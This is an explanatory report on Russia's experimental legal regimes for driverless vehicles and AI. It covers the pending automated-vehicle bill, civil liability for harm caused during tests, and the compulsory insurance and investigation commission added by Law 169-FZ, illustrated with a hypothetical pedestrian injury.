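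Remote monitoring could help someone with a chronic illness who lives far from a clinic. A doctor who sees readings every day may notice a problem that they would miss by seeing the patient every few months. But the patient depends on a working device, a reliable connection and someone to check the readings. If monitoring replaces appointments, the doctor may miss symptoms that the device does not measure.

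Whether a regime lowers patients' protection depends on what the programme puts in place of the ordinary rules. Advance notice and legal consent protect patients less than they seem to, because a sick person may struggle to assess a list of legal exemptions and may accept them to avoid a long wait. The duty to explain how to get the same service outside the experiment applies to public services, so patients of a private telemedicine company may not be told.

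A passenger in a driverless taxi can consent to a test after reading a notice, but a cyclist beside the taxi cannot, so the programme has to protect the cyclist through technical requirements and supervision. In medicine, consent can provide more of the protection, provided that patients have a real choice.

### From experiment to permanent law

"Personal medical assistants" is the only regime that officials have reported as both complete and followed by a decision to change general regulation. Its new rules could build on the legal duties that doctors and clinics already have towards their patients. The vehicle tests lacked this advantage because much of road law applies to the driver, whose duties a permanent regime for driverless vehicles has to reassign.

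The federal bill on highly automated vehicles attempts this. According to Коммерсантъ, the transport ministry has worked on it since 2021, with many rounds of discussion and revision. The government approved the first driverless vehicle regime in 2022, after that work had begun. The ministry published a draft for public discussion in January 2026, and ПРАЙМ reported in November that the bill was before the government's legislative commission. The government submitted it to the Duma as bill 34168-9 on 13 November.

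The bill relies on a scale of automation with five levels. At levels one and two, the system only assists the driver. The bill covers the other three:

- **Level three:** the car drives itself, but a driver must take over when it signals.
- **Level four:** the car needs nobody at the wheel under specified conditions.
- **Level five:** the system can drive in any road conditions.

All these vehicles would need compulsory insurance, a "black box" that continuously records their operation and a connection to ERA-GLONASS, Russia's emergency call system. According to РАПСИ, vehicles at levels four and five could drive themselves only while connected to a remote support service. The service's operators would monitor the vehicles and could take control. They would also have to stop or restrict a vehicle if the police, the FSB or any of several other agencies demanded it.

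Other provisions would require companies to store operating data only in Russia and foreign manufacturers to have a representative there with a bank guarantee. Authorised workshops would carry out most maintenance, and foreign investors could hold no more than half the capital in these workshops. These rules may make it easier to investigate faults, but they also favour domestic developers, including those with experience under the experimental regimes.

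Under the remote support requirement, as in the supervised stages of the tram tests, the human moves away from the controls but can still intervene. The bill applies the requirement to any owner who meets its conditions, whereas a regime covers only its named subjects. The bill also covers tram tracks, so the tram tests could eventually lead to ordinary services under the same statute.

The experiments' influence on the bill is hard to establish. The drafters refer to the current tests, and officials could draw on several years of experience when revising the text. But the bill leaves vehicle safety requirements to later government decrees, so the detailed lessons from testing, such as how quickly a remote operator must respond, may matter more for those decrees than for the statute.

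The timetable also departs from the usual order, in which officials evaluate a regime before the general rules change. The bill is due to take effect on 1 September 2027, but the truck regime runs until 2028, so parliament would vote on permanent rules before officials had written the final report on the trucks.

A practical reason to vote before the final report is that the companies could otherwise lose their exemptions before the statute passes. Парламентская газета reported that Senator Ivan Evstifeev, deputy chair of the upper house's economic policy committee, called in October 2026 for a timely and balanced move to full regulation. But an early vote also weakens the evaluation, because any negative findings would arrive after the permanent rules were in force. Publishing interim data on accidents and interventions before the Duma votes would reduce this problem.

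The bill, which would amend eight existing laws, still needs parliament's approval, and its start date depends on other work. The transport ministry has until September 2027 to prepare separate changes to the administrative and criminal codes. If any of this is delayed, driverless vehicles will continue to rely on experimental regimes.

Law 243-FZ, the July 2026 statute on large AI models, has a much weaker connection to the experiments. It concerns the development of general-purpose models, while the regimes that Kolesnikov described tested vehicles, aircraft, medical care and public services. Trials of driverless trucks can provide evidence about remote supervision, but little about how to regulate language models. No published evaluation links the statute to the results of a federal regime.

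## Who pays when a test causes harm

A driverless vehicle can injure someone even when its operator follows every rule in the programme. Law 258-FZ, in force since January 2021, requires whoever causes harm during a test to pay for it. Law 169-FZ, in force since 5 January 2025, added compulsory insurance terms and a commission to investigate harm caused with AI.

### The rule of 2020

Under Article 5(4) of Law 258-FZ, whoever causes harm to a person's life, health or property, or to an organisation's property, must compensate the victim under civil law, even if the subject of the regime acted lawfully. The rule does not cover a leak of personal data that causes no injury or property damage.

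Under Article 1064 of the Civil Code, people who cause harm lawfully have to pay only if a statute requires it, as Article 5(4) does. If a programme allows delivery robots on pavements and a robot knocks someone over while obeying all the programme's rules, the company cannot avoid paying by pointing to the government's permission. Without this rule, bystanders injured in approved tests might have had to bear the cost themselves.

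Article 5(4) does not specify whether a company can still escape liability by proving that it was not at fault, as the Civil Code normally allows. This matters little for road vehicles, because Article 1079 of the Code makes those who use them liable regardless of fault. But it could decide a case in which software controlling a building's pumps causes a flood in the shop next door.

Delivery robots fall somewhere in between. The civil law scholar Tatiana Ivanova writes in *Определение круга субъектов ответственности за вред, причиненный высокоавтоматизированным транспортным средством* (2026) that an activity counts as especially dangerous mainly because it is hard to control and can do serious harm. A small robot may be hard to control, but it can do much less harm than a car.

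Before 2025, a programme could require the subject to insure its liability but did not have to. A proposer could therefore leave insurance out of its draft unless officials insisted on it.

### When several companies contribute to an accident

When a human driver runs a red light, it is usually clear who caused the accident, but a driverless vehicle may depend on a software developer, a manufacturer, an operator who maintains it and a network that sends it road data. The AI system itself cannot pay because Russian law does not treat it as a person.

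If a vehicle fails to recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain, the developer may have trained the system on too few rainy scenes, the operator may have left a camera dirty, and the remote supervisor may have reacted late. Article 5(4) makes "the person who caused the harm" responsible, but it contains no rule for dividing responsibility among the three.

Ivanova argues that those who can be held liable should include software developers, software suppliers and providers of digital road infrastructure. A mistake in recognising an object can injure someone even if the vehicle has no mechanical defect, and a faulty signal from the road can cause errors in a system that otherwise works well. She would apply special rules for dividing liability only at automation levels four and five, where the vehicle does not need a driver.

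### What Law 169-FZ added

The government proposed the law as bill 512628-8, and the Duma passed it on 19 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*. It became law on 8 July.

Every programme must now include terms on liability insurance for companies and sole traders. The insurance covers harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm caused by AI-based solutions, according to an official summary from the Odessky district, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*. The summary refers to insurance for "participants", which under Law 258-FZ include customers as well as subjects. Here the word probably means the subjects, since they carry out the tests.

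lifeinsurance.kz's *Law on insurance of risks from the AI technology use* describes the duty as one for "AI developers". This is misleading, because a developer may only supply software to the company running the test. It would then not be a subject, and the duty might not apply to it.

The law aims to keep records of the AI technologies used and to let people find out who is responsible for harm, according to Zuykov's *AI News Digest* (2024), a law firm's summary. This could help a victim who knows only the operator's logo on the vehicle. The digest does not explain who keeps the records or who may see them.

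**The commission.** If AI-based solutions cause harm in a regime, the ministry in charge of the field must set up a commission to establish the circumstances. For a driverless taxi, that is the transport ministry. Other interested parties may join, including business representatives and experts. The commission examines:

- the nature and extent of the harm
- the circumstances, including technical failures and errors in developing or introducing the AI
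- whether anyone needs to take measures to prevent similar harm

The government has since approved rules on how ministries form commissions, consider cases and write conclusions, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). Published summaries do not give deadlines for completing an investigation.

Garant explains that the Ministry of Economic Development can suspend a company's status as a subject of the regime on the basis of a commission's conclusion. The commission cannot do this itself. Under the 2021 text of Article 12, a suspension lasts until the company corrects its violations. This rule fits poorly with AI accidents, because a system can injure someone without any violation of the programme. None of the summaries describes a power to remove a company permanently because of a commission's findings, so removal probably still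 depends on the general grounds.

A programme must set out how participants may use intellectual property created during the regime. For example, data from an operator's trips may improve a developer's software, and both companies may want to use the improved version after the test.

Some accounts exaggerate the law's effect on liability. The firm Zuykov writes that the law widens the range of people responsible for harm, but does not say who was added. The firm also lists compensation for lawfully caused harm among the important provisions, although Article 5(4) already required such compensation.

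The same law made regimes easier to start. It dropped the ban on proposers whose directors have criminal records and cut the minimum time for considering and establishing a regime from 90 to 50 working days, according to Moscow Polytechnic University (2024) in *Дайджест новостей нормативного правового регулирования рынка Автонет*. Compulsory insurance partly balances these changes, since companies can start testing sooner but must be insured for the harm they cause.

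### Example: a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian

Suppose a taxi company runs a driverless car as the subject of a federal regime, using software from a developer that is not a subject. The car fails to recognise a woman on a pedestrian crossing and breaks her leg. She has never booked a driverless taxi or agreed to take part in a test.

The amendment changes less for her than its insurance and investigation rules might suggest:

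| Question | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does she sue? | The taxi company | The taxi company |
| On what ground? | Article 1079 of the Civil Code | Article 1079 of the Civil Code |
| Who provides insurance? | The ordinary motor insurer, plus another insurer if the programme requires it | The ordinary motor insurer, plus cover under the programme's compulsory terms |
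| Who investigates? | The police and, in a lawsuit, court-appointed experts | The same bodies and the transport ministry's commission |
| What must she prove? | Her injury, her losses and the taxi's role in causing them | The same |

Her claim does not depend on consent. Article 19 requires subjects to inform outsiders whose rights a test may affect, for example through signs at the entrance to the test area. The law does not treat walking past a sign as consent.

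The programme cannot take away an injured person's right to sue without proving that the taxi company was at fault, unless the Civil Code itself allows this. The company can avoid liability by proving that the person intended the harm or that force majeure caused it. If the person was grossly negligent, a court can reduce their compensation for the injury but cannot refuse it altogether.

She does not have to explain why the software failed. Suing the developer would be harder, because she would need to link its work to the accident and the developer could try to prove it was not at fault. The Civil Code's strict liability for defective products would probably not help, since it applies to goods bought for consumer use and the taxi company bought its car for business.

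Insurance helps an injured person most if the taxi company cannot pay. Where liability insurance is compulsory, Article 931 of the Civil Code also lets the victim claim directly from the insurer, up to the insured sum. The company must pay any remaining loss. The protection therefore depends on the programme's terms, and if the limit is low, a seriously injured person could still have to rely on the company's own money.

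The commission's findings may matter more to the companies than to the pedestrian. After paying the pedestrian, the taxi company or its insurer may try to recover the money from the developer. Their claim would be stronger if the commission found that the developer's error caused the accident. If the commission finds that a dirty camera caused it, the taxi company will probably bear the cost.

### Weaknesses in the insurance rules

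In *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* (2024), Petr Battakhov and Julia Ovchinnikova, legal researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences, criticise the new insurance rules. They object mainly that the law does not clearly identify who is liable for harm caused by AI.

This can leave a gap in the insurance. A company may insure its own liability or someone else's, but the policy pays out only if it covers whoever is liable. If a taxi company's policy covers only the developer and a court holds the taxi company liable, the insurer does not have to pay. One policy covering both companies would largely solve this. The gap is more serious for other kinds of AI than for vehicles, because Article 1079 makes it fairly clear who needs cover for a vehicle.

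Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also want a statute rather than individual programmes to define the insured event, the insured sum and the payment procedure. Companies cannot refuse compulsory insurance, so they need to know its terms. Article 936 of the Civil Code supports this view because it provides for a statute to set the risks and minimum sums for compulsory insurance.

The case for setting insured sums in each programme is that risks vary widely. A remote blood pressure monitor and a driverless lorry do not need the same insured sum. A statute could set a minimum for each field and let programmes require more. The minimum would stop proposers from drafting programmes with very little cover.

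Insurers may struggle to set a fair premium. They must estimate how often accidents will happen and how much each will cost, but Russia has published no accident rates for its driverless vehicle tests. If the true rate could be anywhere from one accident per 300,000 kilometres to one per three million, the expected cost per kilometre varies tenfold. Insurers can limit their risk by capping payments, covering small fleets and adjusting premiums as data arrive. But these measures protect insurers better than victims, and high premiums could keep smaller developers out of the regimes.

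The rules also omit environmental damage, which Battakhov and Ovchinnikova want them to cover. An agricultural drone could spray the wrong field and pollute a stream without injuring anyone or damaging private property. Russian environmental law already requires polluters to pay, but the compulsory insurance and the commission do not extend to this damage.

### How much weight the commission carries

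The ministry that sets up the commission also helped approve the regime, so a finding that the programme was unsafe would reflect badly on its own decision. Including outside experts reduces the risk of bias, and the Ministry of Economic Development decides on suspension. But that ministry also assessed the original proposal, so neither ministry is fully independent.

None of the published summaries describes the commission's findings as binding on a court. Under Russia's general rules of civil procedure, no evidence has predetermined weight, so a judge could order a separate expert examination and reach a different conclusion. This protects a pedestrian from a mistaken or biased finding, but she may have to wait for two investigations and pay a lawyer to challenge the commission's account.

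Ivanova proposes two simpler ways to compensate victims. All the companies involved in operating a vehicle could be jointly liable, which would let a victim claim the full amount from any of them. Or they could all pay into a compensation fund. Both options would spare victims a dispute about software, but joint liability could expose a small supplier to a claim far larger than the value of its contract. A fund could weaken the incentive to prevent accidents unless companies with worse safety records paid more.

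### Liability under the permanent rules

The transport ministry's June 2026 draft bill on driverless vehicles required the vehicle's owner to pay compensation, according to CNews (2026) in *За аварии с беспилотными авто в России будут платить владельцы машин, а не разработчики*. But when the government submitted the bill in November, the ministry said the owner, the manufacturer or the system's developer could be liable, depending on the circumstances, ПРАЙМ reported.

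These positions may be compatible. Ivanova describes an earlier draft in which the owner was liable by default, but liability could shift to the manufacturer for a design defect, the remote dispatcher for poor supervision or the dealer for bad maintenance. This would be worse for victims than Article 1079 if they had to find the right defendant themselves. It would work better if the owner paid first and then recovered the money from whoever caused the accident.

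People harmed by tests outside transport cannot rely on the July 2026 law on large AI models to fill the gaps. The Gaidar Institute (2026), an economic research centre, notes in *Новые законы в России* that smaller but potentially high-risk systems remain outside current regulation.

The June 2026 amendment, Law 211-FZ, makes the civil law rule more important because regimes can now start in fields with no rules of their own. In finance, for example, the central bank's draft *О внесении изменения в пункт 3.6 Указания Банка России* (Банк России, 2026) would let a proposer state that no general regulation exists. A victim in such a field could not cite a breach of an ordinary safety standard, so the claim would rest on general civil law and the programme's own requirements.

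### No known cases

There is no known case of a commission meeting or an insurer paying under the new rules, though some may exist, since companies and insurers often settle claims privately. Ivanova refers to crashes in the United States but cites no Russian case under the regimes.

Law 169-FZ also requires the government to send parliament an annual report on the regimes. If the report listed each commission's findings and each insurance payment, insurers could estimate the risks and victims could learn how officials handled similar accidents.
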